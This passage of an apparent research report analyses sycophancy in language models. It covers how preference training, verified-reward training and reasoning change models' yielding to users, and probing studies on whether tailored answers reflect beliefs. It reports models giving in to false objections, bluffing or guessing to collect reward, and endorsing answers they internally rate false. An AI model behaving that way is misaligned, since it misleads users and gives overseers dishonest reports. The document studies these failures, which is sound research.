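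This supports the claim that preference optimisation can make a model yield more to users, but it weakens the usual explanation that raters like agreement. In the delta-learning pairs, the label recorded only which model had written the reply. Human raters may still have influenced the result indirectly, if earlier preference training had made Qwen3-32B more likely to give in. Even so, removing every sycophantic reply from the preference data might not prevent the problem.

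The evidence is limited to how models with 7 to 8 billion parameters respond when challenged on their answers to factual questions. Olmo 3's score on Yang and colleagues' opinion test, which measures deference, barely rose at the DPO stage.

### Why another test found almost no change

Olmo 3's SycEval score barely changed at the same stage, but the two tests differ in almost every respect.

| | Blank and colleagues | SycEval, as run by Yang and colleagues |
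|---|---|---|
| Questions | Multiple-choice, mostly easy | Open-ended mathematics and medicine |
| User's message | Disputes the answer without naming another | Names an invented wrong answer, sometimes with a false argument or citation |
| Timing | After the model's answer | Half before the question, half after the answer |
| Reply | One letter | Free text |
| Scoring | Change of letter | Another model judges correctness |
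| SFT to DPO | 12.5% to 31.6% | 60.5% to 63.8% |

As in Yao and colleagues' experiments, the results depended heavily on whether the user named an alternative answer. When Blank and colleagues repeated their test with six objections that named a wrong answer, such as "But isn't the answer B?", Olmo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. Its rate after SFT was already too high to rise much, so this result alone doesn't show whether DPO makes a model more likely to give in to such objections. Tülu 3's rate had more room to rise, but training on the Qwen3 replies lowered it from 71.4% to 59.7%. The same training more than doubled Tülu 3's rate when the user named no alternative.

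One possible reason is that the two teachers behaved similarly. When the user named a wrong answer, Qwen3-32B gave in 54.0% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 59.1%, so there was almost no difference for a student to learn. This can't be the full explanation, because reversing the labels still lowered Olmo 3's rate on these objections to 81.7%.

Every message in SycEval that disputes a correct answer suggests a specific wrong answer, so the test would largely miss an increase in deference that occurs only when the objection suggests no alternative. The questions and the reply format probably matter too. SycEval's small overall change combines a rise from 46.9% to 53.5% in mathematics with a fall from 86.7% to 82.2% in medicine. A model that replies in free text can also redo a calculation or defend its first answer, which it can't do when it replies with a single letter. Neither study varied these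 features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

Huang and Cai measured Olmo 3 7B a third way, using moral verdicts, and found that assistant training as a whole lowered capitulation in the Instruct version by about 0.15 or less. Capitulation could still have risen during DPO, because they compared the Instruct version with the base model, which Blank and colleagues did not test. SycEval shows a similar path, with a large fall during SFT and a small rise during DPO.

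As in Tülu 3, DPO also changed which moral accounts the model yielded on. Predicting the released Instruct model's pattern of yielding from the SFT checkpoint's pattern removed 53% of the error, compared with 92% from the DPO checkpoint's pattern.

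## Does reward for verified outcomes push towards one answer for every user?

A reward for verified outcomes gives a model no reason to tell the father and the teacher different things about sugar, because the check applies the same standard to both answers. In two open models, however, the RLVR stage barely reduced yielding on any test, and in one of them agreement with users' opinions rose sharply. Reasoning before answering stopped two recent models from adopting users' wrong solutions to puzzles, but the effect of reasoning has to be separated from the effect of the training.

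### One standard for every user

If the recorded answer to the sugar question is "no", a model receives the same reward for giving that answer to the father as to the teacher.

Let a be the reward for agreeing with the user, as before, and let t be the reward for a correct answer. The table gives the total reward for each of three ways of answering across the two conversations.

| Answers | Reward for agreement | Reward for correctness |
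|---|---|---|
| "No" to both | a | 2t |
| "Yes" to the father, "no" to the teacher | 2a | t |
| "Yes" to both | a | 0 |

Tailoring the answer to each user earns the most when only agreement is rewarded, but it loses half of the available reward when only correctness is. When both are rewarded, saying "no" to both users earns more than tailoring if the reward for a correct answer, t, is greater than the reward for agreement, a.

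Developers can keep scoring each conversation separately, and the highest-scoring behaviour will still be to give both users the same answer. The argument also applies to other causes of incoherence, such as the question's wording, its language and the user's apparent age, because none of them changes the recorded answer. Raters' tastes and beliefs no longer matter either. A mistake in the answer key, like a mistake that all the raters share, makes the model's answers less accurate but not less coherent.

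### What happens to the pull of the user's view

The earlier two-user calculation can include the reward for correctness. Like the original calculation, this step is the report's own:

log-odds of "no" for the teacher = l + β(t + a)

log-odds of "no" for the father = l + β(t − a)

Here t has the same role as c, the extra reward that raters gave to the true answer. But t can be much larger, because a checker gives the extra reward every time, while raters are sometimes fooled or prefer a warmer reply. The table shows a model that starts undecided (l = 0) and has βa = 1.

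| βt | "No" to the teacher | "No" to the father | Two-user gap | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 0.46 | 2 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 0.38 | 2 |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 0.10 | 2 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 98% | 0.02 | 2 |

With βt = 3, the gap falls from 46 percentage points to 10, but the difference in log-odds stays at 2. Verified reward can therefore hide the influence of a user's view without removing it.

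The hidden pull towards agreement has a larger effect when the pressure increases. Suppose the father objects more forcefully, which lowers the log-odds of "no" by another 2. With βt = 3, the model's rate of saying "no" to him drops from 88% to 50%. A model that had never learned to favour agreement would drop only from 95% to 73%. The pull also affects answers to questions that no checker has scored. If the same model is undecided about a dispute between a mother and daughter, its gap there is still 0.46.

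Stronger optimisation makes the gap an even less accurate measure of the pull. Doubling β in the row with βt = 3 raises the difference in log-odds from 2 to 4 but shrinks the gap from 10 percentage points to 2.

These formulas describe the exact optimum of training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but individual training steps can behave differently. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) analysed a method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. The push from a prompt is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the probability that the model gives one of two possible verdicts. If a model says "no" to the teacher 92% of the time and to the father 60% of the time, the two pushes are proportional to 0.07 and 0.24. The log-odds of "no" then change more than three times as fast for the father as for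 the teacher, as long as an update on one prompt has little effect on the other. With a weak penalty, such training could shrink the underlying difference as well as the gap, but it can do so directly only if the training problems include some in which the user states a wrong view.

### Problems without a user's opinion

Most mathematics problems and programming tasks don't include anyone's opinion about the answer. A typical problem gives some quantities and asks for another. If no message like the father's appears in training, the reward never directly corrects the model for agreeing with the user.

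Training on a neutral version of the question can still help, because a model that holds its answer more firmly has a smaller gap between its answers to two users with different views, even if those views push it just as hard. This works only if the model learns the answer to that question or a method that produces it.

Adding users' suggestions to the training problems doesn't by itself teach a model to resist bad suggestions. Suppose a model working alone solves 60% of the problems, and the suggestions are right 80% of the time. Copying the suggestion then earns an average reward of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for working alone, so even a perfectly accurate checker would train the model to copy. The model would learn to resist bad suggestions only if it could tell them from good ones, or if the developers included enough bad ones that copying earned less than working alone.

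For questions without an answer key, t is zero. This limits the argument considerably, because released models' answers depend most on the user when the question asks for advice or a moral verdict, and most of those questions have no answer key.

### Rewards that pay for bluffing and guessing

A checker can also fail on questions that do have a right answer. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models to judge whether a short Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. It could also answer "correct", which a few tests can't prove. The model received a reward of r for a confirmed failure and b for any answer of "correct", so it received b even when it called a buggy function "correct".

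If the model finds a working example of the failure with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. Honesty should then survive when

pr / b > 1

One of Bottman and Oblomkov's code models had p = 0.735 before this training, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. They tested the rule in seven set-ups, which also included a logic task and grade-school mathematics with the option of answering "I don't know". No run above the threshold ended in collapse, which they defined as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. In six of the set-ups, they also found a ratio of r to b low enough to make every run collapse. Some runs that began slightly below the threshold recovered, because the model's honest attempts became more successful during training.

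Raising the reward for honesty also helps only up to a point. When pr was three times b, the two code models learned to report bugs that weren't there, and they labeled only 45% and 52% of the correct functions as correct.

A bluffing model can still be coherent, because it tells both the confident programmer and the sceptical reviewer that the code is fine. The risk to coherence is greatest when pr is close to b, because the checker then favours neither verdict. If another part of the training rewards agreement, the model could then give the programmer and the reviewer different verdicts to match their opinions.

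A related weakness is that a reward based only on the outcome rewards lucky guesses. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle in which an object lies under one of four cups, and a model has lifted two of them without finding it. If the model guesses between the remaining two, it is right half the time, and a correct guess gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by lifting another cup.

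Sin and colleagues had three models list which answers were still possible before each move. When the evidence was insufficient and the list still contained several answers, the untrained models committed to one between 3% and 68% of the time, depending on the model and task. Training on the outcome reward lowered the models' average accuracy. The researchers then used a reward that compared each move with the exact probabilities implied by the evidence so far, which reduced premature answers on such turns to between 0.1% and 2.2%.

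None of these puzzles included a user with an opinion. In a conversation, a model can easily use the user's suggestion as its guess. If the father says that the object is under cup 4, a model that gives his answer earns the full outcome reward whenever he is right. A model that has learned to guess might therefore defer to users more on hard problems, even though the checker never rewarded agreement itself.

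### The RLVR stage in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3

Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 both went through RLVR after DPO, and their developers released checkpoints from before and after RLVR. Yang et al. and Blank et al. tested both checkpoints of each model. Higher percentages mean more agreement or yielding.

| Test | Olmo 3, before | Olmo 3, after | Tülu 3, before | Tülu 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, all topics | 81.8% | 93.5% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
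| Opinion, politics | 75.2% | 93.0% | 90.8% | 93.1% |
| Opinion, language research | 79.8% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| Opinion, philosophy | 90.3% | 95.0% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| SycEval, all questions | 63.8% | 67.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| SycEval, mathematics | 53.5% | 60.6% | 23.0% | 24.6% |
| SycEval, medicine | 82.2% | 81.6% | 69.9% | 71.9% |
| ELEPHANT average | 87.9% | 86.8% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| Clears both sides of a moral conflict | 87.6% | 87.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
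| Objection with no alternative | 31.6% | 33.0% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Objection naming a wrong answer | 96.7% | 94.5% | 61.2% | 65.7% |

The last two rows come from Blank and colleagues and the others from Yang and colleagues. The largest drop in the table is 2.2 points. If verified reward strongly pushed these models towards one answer for every user, some tests should show a much bigger drop.

On the opinion test, Olmo 3's answers came to depend much more on the user during RLVR. By the earlier conversion, its two-user gap rose from about 0.64 to 0.87. Its agreement with users rose by about 1.2 log-odds, twice as much as during SFT and DPO combined. The increase was largest on politics, where a checker has no recorded answer to compare with. Tülu 3 also agreed more often after RLVR, but only by about 0.2 log-odds.

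The increase in Olmo 3's agreeableness may not have come from checking answers. In the reasoning version, the reinforcement-learning stage included prompts that no program could fully check. Yang and colleagues tested the Instruct version. If its final stage also rewarded replies based on another model's judgments, then part of that stage was in effect preference training, and those judgments could account for the increase.

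The format of the opinion test may also have contributed to the gap between the two users. A model that has practised finding the answer implied by a problem's text might treat the user's biography as the relevant clue. The gap would still be real, but it would come from a habit learned by solving problems rather than from a reward for pleasing people.

A third possibility is that RLVR made the model more decisive in general. Yang and colleagues sampled each answer three times. If Olmo 3 already leaned towards the user on most questions, training that turned weak leanings into near-certainties would raise the agreement rate, even if the user's view carried no more weight than before. To test this, researchers would need to measure each answer's probability with and without the user's view, as Yao and colleagues did with other checkpoints. A change in how often the model declined to take a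 side is a less likely explanation, because the number of scorable answers varied only slightly between checkpoints.

The rise on mathematics questions is harder to fit with the argument for verified reward, because mathematics has clear answer keys. Olmo 3 abandoned a correct answer in 53.5% of disputes before RLVR and 60.6% after it. Each figure has a 95% margin of about 2.5 points, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. But the two checkpoints may have initially answered different questions correctly. If RLVR taught the model to solve some harder problems, the later score would include them, and the model might abandon its answers to those problems more easily than its other answers.

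Blank and colleagues' test avoids this difficulty because every model initially answered all the questions correctly. Olmo 3 gave in to objections about as often after RLVR as before it, which suggests that the increase in capitulation that DPO had caused remained. The questions were mostly easy, so the result is weak evidence about hard mathematics.

On mathematics, Tülu 3 accepted false corrections about as often after (24.6%) as before (23.0%), but its acceptance of true corrections fell from 73.5% to 62.3%. The true corrections apply to questions that the model first got wrong, and that set may also have changed. Even so, the drop could look like an improvement in a study that measured only how often the model changed its answer.

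### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

Olmo 3's RL-Zero models are a cleaner test because they skipped both SFT and DPO. Huang and Cai examined five of them, each trained on a different type of task. The table shows how well the base model's pattern of yielding on the moral accounts predicted each trained model's pattern, again measured by the share of error removed.

| Olmo 3 7B model | Error removed by the base model's pattern |
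|---|---|
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 94% |
| RL-Zero, code | 91% |
| RL-Zero, general tasks | 81% |
| RL-Zero, mixture | 58% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 33% |
| Instruct (SFT, DPO and RL) | 9% |
| Think (SFT, DPO and RL) | 4% |

After training on mathematics or code, the models still yielded on nearly the same accounts as the base model. The two-user formulas predict this when the reward never depends on a user's view. If the base model already favours each user's view by d log-odds on some moral account, rewards for solving equations don't change d.

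Reward for instruction following changed the pattern much more, even though a program can check many instructions, such as a word limit or a required format. This is possibly because the reward trains the model to do what the user asks. The model could then become more willing to change a verdict when a user wants it to, or it could learn to treat that kind of request differently. The scores show that the pattern changed but not whether the model yielded more often, so they can't be used to tell which happened.

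A high score doesn't prove that the amount of yielding stayed the same either, because a model could yield twice as much on every account and keep its pattern. The scores might also be high because training on mathematics and code changed these models very little outside those subjects. Prompt format also affected the scores. When Huang and Cai used a chat format instead of plain text, the general-task model's score dropped from 81% to 20%.

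Reinforcement learning after DPO usually left the pattern of yielding largely intact. It did so in Olmo 3 Instruct, even though the model's agreement rose sharply on Yang and colleagues' opinion test, which used different questions and measured the amount of agreement. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model was an exception, since most of its pattern formed during RLVR. So verified training can change how a model responds to users, but there is little sign that it systematically makes those responses more consistent.

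### Reasoning models under pressure

Developers commonly use verified rewards to train reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. If these rewards made models' views more stable, we might expect reasoning models to resist pressure from users better than other models do.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) compared three reasoning models with three other models from the same companies. Each model judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or invented. After each answer, the user said that it was wrong and that he believed the opposite. The reasoning models then called 11.3 percentage points more of the reviews genuine than in a separate test without the objection. The increase for the other models was 11.0 points.

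Those nearly identical figures are weak evidence that the two groups gave in to the user equally. The user contradicted every answer, so he argued for "genuine" on some reviews and "invented" on others. A model that first called half the reviews genuine and then reversed 30% of its answers of each kind would still call half of them genuine.

The share of judgments that went from right to wrong is more informative.

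| Company | Reasoning model | Right to wrong | Other model | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 18.0% | GPT-4.1 | 13.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.5% | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 19.5% | V3 | 27.5% |
| Average | | 17.3% | | 21.5% |

The reasoning models did better in two pairs and worse in one. Jittham reports that the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.156), though a simple test that treats all 600 judgments in each group as independent gives about 0.07. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. Across the six models, changes from right to wrong exceeded changes from wrong to right by about 13 points, which should have lowered accuracy by about the same amount, but accuracy fell by only 6.3 points. All six models are well behind current ones, and the models in each pair may differ in size and training data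 as well as in reasoning.

The task gave the models little evidence to reason from, and no amount of reasoning could prove that a reviewer had stayed in a hotel. People can identify invented hotel reviews only slightly more often than chance, and the best of the six models was right 73.5% of the time before any objection.

### The same model with and without reasoning

Comparing different models mixes the effect of reasoning while answering with the effects of training. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, separated them by testing Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna both with reasoning off and with it at maximum. They also tested six other models with reasoning off.

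Each conversation began with a neutral question. Over the next three turns, the user insisted more and more directly on a particular answer. For questions with a known solution, the user's answer was always wrong. The main score was the share of conversations in which the model endorsed the user's answer at the end, excluding those in which it had already endorsed it at the start.

The researchers varied how hard it was to check the user's claim. In their logic puzzles, a set of clues determines facts such as which pet the Dane owns, and the user might claim that the Dane owns the dog. In each of twelve pairs of questions, both questions used the same puzzle and clues, but refuting the user's claim took only one clue in one question and at least four in the other.

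| Question | Models that adopted the user's answer, reasoning off |
|---|---|
| Common or medical facts | 1.3% |
| Puzzle, one clue refutes the claim | 6.4% |
| Quantity that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Disputed public policy | 13.1% |
| Puzzle, four or more clues needed | 29.7% |
| Personal choice | 77.0% |

The figures are averages over conversations with eight models. When models yielded to the user on the harder puzzles, they usually didn't know the answer. They adopted the user's wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations about problems they could not solve, and in 3.5% of those about problems they usually solved. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues judged whether a model could solve a problem from its first answers to that problem in other conversations, so a lapse in the conversation they were scoring didn't affect the classification.

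With reasoning at maximum, neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.6 Luna adopted a wrong answer on any of the harder puzzles. With reasoning off, they did so at rates of 19.2% and 12.5%, respectively. Since each model's training was the same in both conditions, the reasoning must explain the difference. Working through the clues gives the correct answer a large lead over the wrong ones, so the user's insistence no longer overturns it. Two users who pushed different wrong answers would then get the same solution.

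A personal choice has no solution to work out. If models endorsed each of two opposite choices in 77% of conversations when the user favored it, the two-user gap would be at least 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54. The researchers pushed only one position per question, so this figure is an illustration, not their result. Some of the agreement may be reasonable, because people know things about their own lives that a model doesn't.

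The low rate on disputed policies shows that a model can hold its position without a checkable answer. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the low rate to training that discourages models from taking sides, and found that the rate varied widely between models. Training a model not to take sides requires a rule about how to behave, which an answer key for mathematics doesn't supply.

### Training and reasoning as separate influences

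Rewarding verified outcomes could make a model's answers more consistent in two ways. It could change what the model says when it answers immediately, or it could teach the model to reason well, which helps only when it reasons before answering. There is better evidence for the second.

Huang and Cai read Olmo 3's verdicts without letting it reason first, even in the Think version, which its developers had trained to reason before answering. In that version, assistant training as a whole raised capitulation by roughly 0.15 or less. That training also included SFT and DPO, so RLVR may not have caused the rise. But training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will be firmer when it answers without reasoning.

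The experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna has the opposite limitation. It shows how reasoning affects finished models, but not how much of that effect came from verified rewards. A model before RLVR might also resist users better if it wrote out its reasoning. To separate the effects of RLVR and reasoning, researchers would need to test checkpoints from before and after RLVR, each with and without reasoning, and have users argue for opposite answers to the same questions.

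## Do tailored answers show changed beliefs or only changed statements?

A model that tells the father "yes" and the teacher "no" has made inconsistent statements, but it may not have inconsistent beliefs. Preference training scores only the reply, so agreeing with the father gets the same reward whether the model has come to treat the sugar claim as true or just writes that it is. Users' opinions often seem to change models' answers more than their value as evidence justifies. It is less clear whether the models keep their original view internally, or had a stable one to begin with.

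In this section, we say a model believes a claim if one internal state explains much of how the model uses that claim, including how it answers rephrased questions, reasons and makes decisions.

### Three readings

The model may have no settled view. In that case, it builds its answer from whatever is in the prompt, including the father's opinion, and neither "yes" nor "no" is what it believes.

The model may instead have a view and misstate it. It would then treat the claim as false in both conversations but write "yes" to the father.

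The model may instead treat the user's opinion as evidence. The father's opinion would then raise the probability the model assigns to the claim, and the teacher's would lower it.

| | No settled view | Misstated view | Rational updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose opinion has most effect | Depends on wording | The user's | The best-informed person's |
| Internal signs of the original answer | Weak or unstable | Stay strong | Weaken as the answer changes |
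| Later decisions | Vary with the prompt | Follow the original answer | Follow the new answer |

Whether training makes a model's beliefs inconsistent depends on which reading is right. If the model misstates its view, training has made its statements inconsistent without changing its beliefs. If it has no settled view, training had no consistent belief to disturb, although it could still make the answers vary more. If it updates rationally, its beliefs do differ between conversations, but some of that difference is justified. The father and the teacher get incompatible answers in all three cases, so cross-context coherence fails.

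### How far should one opinion move a model?

Bayes' rule gives the size of a rational shift:

log-odds of the claim afterwards = log-odds before + ln[P(father says it | claim true) / P(father says it | claim false)]

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Many parents believe the sugar myth even though it is false, so the ratio can't be far above 1. Suppose 60% of parents would state the belief if it were true and 50% would state it if it were false. That makes the ratio 1.2, so a model that was 95% sure of "no" should become 94% sure. If the teacher's opinion is equally informative, the model should be 96% sure when talking to her. Even this difference may be too large, because many parents already express the same impression in the pretraining text.

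Larger shifts can be rational on other questions. A model that gives a claim a 50% probability should move to 75% if the evidence is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. Users are often well informed about their own lives, so rational updating is hardest to rule out on personal and moral questions, where models' answers also depend most on the user.

The formula can also be used to work out how reliable a user would have to be to justify a given shift. A shift of s log-odds is rational only if the likelihood ratio is e^s. In three released models that Yao and colleagues tested, a user's opinion shifted the answer by two to four log-odds more than a bare mention of the same option did. To justify that, the likelihood ratio would have to be between about 7 and 55. On a question with four options, a user whose mistakes were spread evenly would have to be right between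 71% and 95% of the time. Mistral, one of the three models, was right on only 58% of such exam questions. But released models tend to be overconfident, so a shift of one log-odds in their output may represent a smaller change in belief.

Bayes' rule also implies that firmer answers should take more objections to change, but several of the trained models in that study changed even their firmest answers when the user named an alternative.

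Other results fit rational updating better. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions with known answers, adding a wrong suggestion from either the user or a Stanford professor. Five models followed the professor more often than the user. In 23 of 24 comparisons, models were also more likely to adopt the suggestion if their original answer had been wrong. Models are usually less sure of their wrong answers, so a rational updater would show this pattern, but so would a model with no settled view.

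### The user's opinion compared with someone else's

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) argue that rational updating doesn't fully explain sycophancy. They asked models to estimate probabilities in three tasks: how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether an action was acceptable in a given country. They asked each question with no opinion, with the opinion of a named third person, and with the same opinion from the user. If models treated the opinion only as evidence, the user's opinion should change their estimates about as much as the third person's.

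| Model | Shift from a third person's opinion (log-odds) | Further shift when the opinion is the user's (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The further shift was statistically significant in all six models. It would move an estimate from 50% to 76% in the smallest model, but only to about 52% in GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The argument is therefore much stronger for the small Llama models than for the two commercial ones.

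The comparison could understate or overstate sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues note that mentioning only one person's opinion may hint that the user shares it, in which case the third-person version also contains some sycophancy. But a model could also reasonably assume that the user knows more about the situation than a stranger does, and give the user's opinion more weight for that reason.

They also calculated how far each model's estimates were from what Bayes' rule implied, given the model's own stated probabilities. A user's opinion that pushed an estimate higher necessarily increased the error if the estimate was already too high, and usually reduced it if the estimate was too low. The calculation gave the opinion no weight as evidence, so even a small, justified response could count as an error. The difference between the results for the user and the third person is therefore better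 evidence of sycophancy than these error scores.

Atwell and colleagues treat the probabilities a model states as behavioural commitments and make no claim about its internal states. Testing whether the original answer is still represented inside the model requires access to the network's internals.

### Looking for the original answer inside the network

A language model processes text in layers, each revising the activations from the one before. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from one layer's activations, such as the correct answer to a question. If a model is misstating its view, a probe might still predict the original answer while the model writes a different one.

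*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested three models on medical licensing questions with a hint that named a wrong answer and was attributed to one of four people, from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. On questions that the models had answered correctly without a hint, the physician's hint reduced accuracy to 15% in Llama 3.1 8B, 29% in Qwen3 8B and 34% in Gemma 2 9B. Hints attributed to less qualified people reduced accuracy less. Rational updating predicts this order, and some deference to a physician is reasonable for models that got only about 60% of the questions right on their own.

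The researchers trained probes to identify the correct letter from activations recorded without hints, then tested them on activations recorded with hints. In Gemma, on questions where the physician's hint had changed the answer, the probes' accuracy dropped from above 90% to about 5% in the later layers, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The drop was smaller when the hint came from a source with less authority. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the model's knowledge of the correct answer.

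That conclusion goes further than the evidence. On these questions, the correct letter was also the letter the model would have written without the hint. The probes may have learned to detect the letter the model was about to write rather than its medical knowledge. Accuracy far below chance fits this explanation, because it means the probes were consistently predicting the hinted letter.

One of the paper's examples also suggests that the hint doesn't erase what the model knows. A man with type 1 diabetes has gone three days without insulin, and Gemma has to choose the expected values in his urine. It correctly reasons, with and without the hint, that acidity is high and bicarbonate is low, but with the hint it then selects an option that lists high bicarbonate. The knowledge was still available, but it didn't determine the final answer. We can't tell from a single case how often this happens.

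In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a probe distinguished agreement with false claims from other replies, including agreement with true claims. It ranked a random sycophantic example above a random non-sycophantic one 94% of the time. The probe needed information about both whether the reply agreed with the user and whether the user was right, so the model seems to have some information about the truth even when its reply endorses a falsehood. We would expect this if models misstate their views.

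### How the answer changes during reasoning

Feng and colleagues used a different method, called a tuned lens, to follow three open models' answers as they reasoned. Activations in the middle of a network don't directly correspond to words. A tuned lens learns a translation for each layer so that its activations predict the model's final output as closely as possible. The researchers could then compare two possible answers at any layer:

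lean = score of the answer given without the suggestion − score of the suggested answer

A positive lean favours the original answer and a negative one favours the suggestion. The researchers divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and measured the lean at each stage.

Before the models wrote any reasoning, their final layers usually favoured the user's suggested answer. When a model's reasoning led it back to its original answer, the final layers shifted steadily towards that answer as it wrote. In other conversations, they favoured the original answer at first and then shifted towards the user's. These patterns are more consistent with a model that works out its answer as it writes than with one that holds a fixed view and hides it in the last line.

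The researchers had sorted the conversations by their final answers, so the lean was bound to end on the matching side, and only the path it took there is informative. A tuned lens learns to predict the model's output, so it shows the answer the model is on course to give, which may differ from what the model believes.

The models' written reasoning gave some support to the idea that they were misstating their beliefs. When models gave the wrong answer a user had suggested to a question with a known answer, the most common fault was inconsistent reasoning, which supported another answer, or none, and then abruptly concluded in favour of the user's suggestion.

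### Information that a model contains but may not use

A probe can succeed by finding information that plays no part in producing the answer. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B factual questions, then objected to the answers without offering an alternative. Probes on Gemma's activations distinguished cases where the model gave in from cases where it kept its answer with up to 99.6% accuracy. The probes' examples appear to have included the model's reply to the objection, so the probes could have scored well partly by detecting apologies.

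To test whether the model used this information, the researchers shifted the activations away from the direction the probe associated with capitulation. They tried this in the main stream of activations that runs through the network, in the feed-forward blocks that transform it, and in the attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another.

| Where researchers changed the activations | Gemma, correct answers dropped | Llama, correct answers dropped |
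|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Main stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Feed-forward blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

In Gemma, the probe with 99.6% accuracy gave a direction that did nothing to reduce capitulation. The attention heads seem to have had more influence on the answer. (The paper calls the unmodified models "base", but their replies read like those of trained assistants, so these rates say little about models before assistant training.)

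Genadi and colleagues also tried a direction that earlier researchers had linked to truthfulness. Steering Gemma along it made both its first and second answers more accurate, but the model dropped correct answers just as often. Knowing the answer and sticking to it therefore seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms. A model could know the answer without sticking to it, which the misstatement reading assumes is possible.

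### A shared route for different cues

Interventions on attention heads also suggest that much of the shift has little to do with beliefs about the user. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions. Some cues were opinions from the user, while others were irrelevant facts about a wrong option, mislabelled examples or fake earlier answers. In four of five model families, the number of answers the cues changed in the base model was less than 4% of the number they changed in the released model. Olmo 2 dropped 5.3% of its correct answers as a base model and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The researchers concluded that assistant training largely shapes models' susceptibility to these cues.

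*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), a later paper by the same lead author, qualifies that conclusion. Most base models rarely answered correctly in the chat format, so there were few correct answers for a cue to change. In plain text, base models often followed the cues. On the same plain-text questions, later training significantly reduced cue-following in four of six models and increased it in one.

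Four kinds of cue worked mainly through the same few attention heads. The researchers replaced the output of eight heads with what those heads produced on the same question without the cue. In three of five models, this reversed 69–92% of the changed answers, while replacing random heads reversed at most 8%. An irrelevant fact is neither good evidence nor an opinion to flatter, so its use of the same heads as the other cues suggests that the models are partly responding to whichever option the prompt emphasises. This favours the interpretation that the model has no settled view.

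The replacement may have brought the correct answer in from the other run, so it doesn't prove that the answer was still present when the model followed the cue. The shared heads also played only a modest role when models answered in free text.

In 12 of 13 tests on Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, cues gained influence over the probability of the wrong option during reinforcement learning with verified rewards, the stage after DPO. Confidence on questions without cues did not reliably fall. The researchers then swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after this stage. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved the size of its effect 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level, while answers without cues stayed correct. This last stage therefore seems to have changed how much weight the models gave to a suggestion, without making them less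 sure of the answer when there was no suggestion.

### Stated confidence and decisions

If a model has a single belief about an answer, different measures of its confidence should usually rise and fall together. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared four measures in the same conversations: the model's stated confidence, the probability of the words in its answer, a probe trained to recognise correct first answers, and the probability it gave to "true" when asked to assess its own answer.

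The measures often disagreed. As a user kept talking to Qwen2.5 7B, the model's stated confidence fell even when its accuracy stayed flat or rose, while the probability it assigned to its own words often rose. The probe's score rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the correct one, so it was measuring something other than truth. That result held on new questions only for this model.

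One measure suggests that models give tailored answers they don't believe. When a user talked Qwen2.5 7B into switching from a correct answer to a wrong one, the probability it assigned to its answer being true fell by 0.85 on average, so it rated the new answer as probably false.

A model's decisions offer another check on its stated beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the same case and asked it to choose an action. If the stated probability contains everything the model knows about the diagnosis, then

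action ⊥ true diagnosis | stated probability

This means that, among patients with the same stated probability, the model's actions should not help predict who is ill. Suppose a model states 30% for a hundred patients but recommends treatment mainly for those who turn out to have the condition. Its decisions then reflect information that its stated probability left out. The researchers also tested whether the model's actions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose.

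The models' stated probabilities did not capture all the information in their decisions, but the difference was small for the strongest models. A strong model's stated probability can therefore be a fairly good guide to how it will act, at least in medical cases where no user has offered an opinion.

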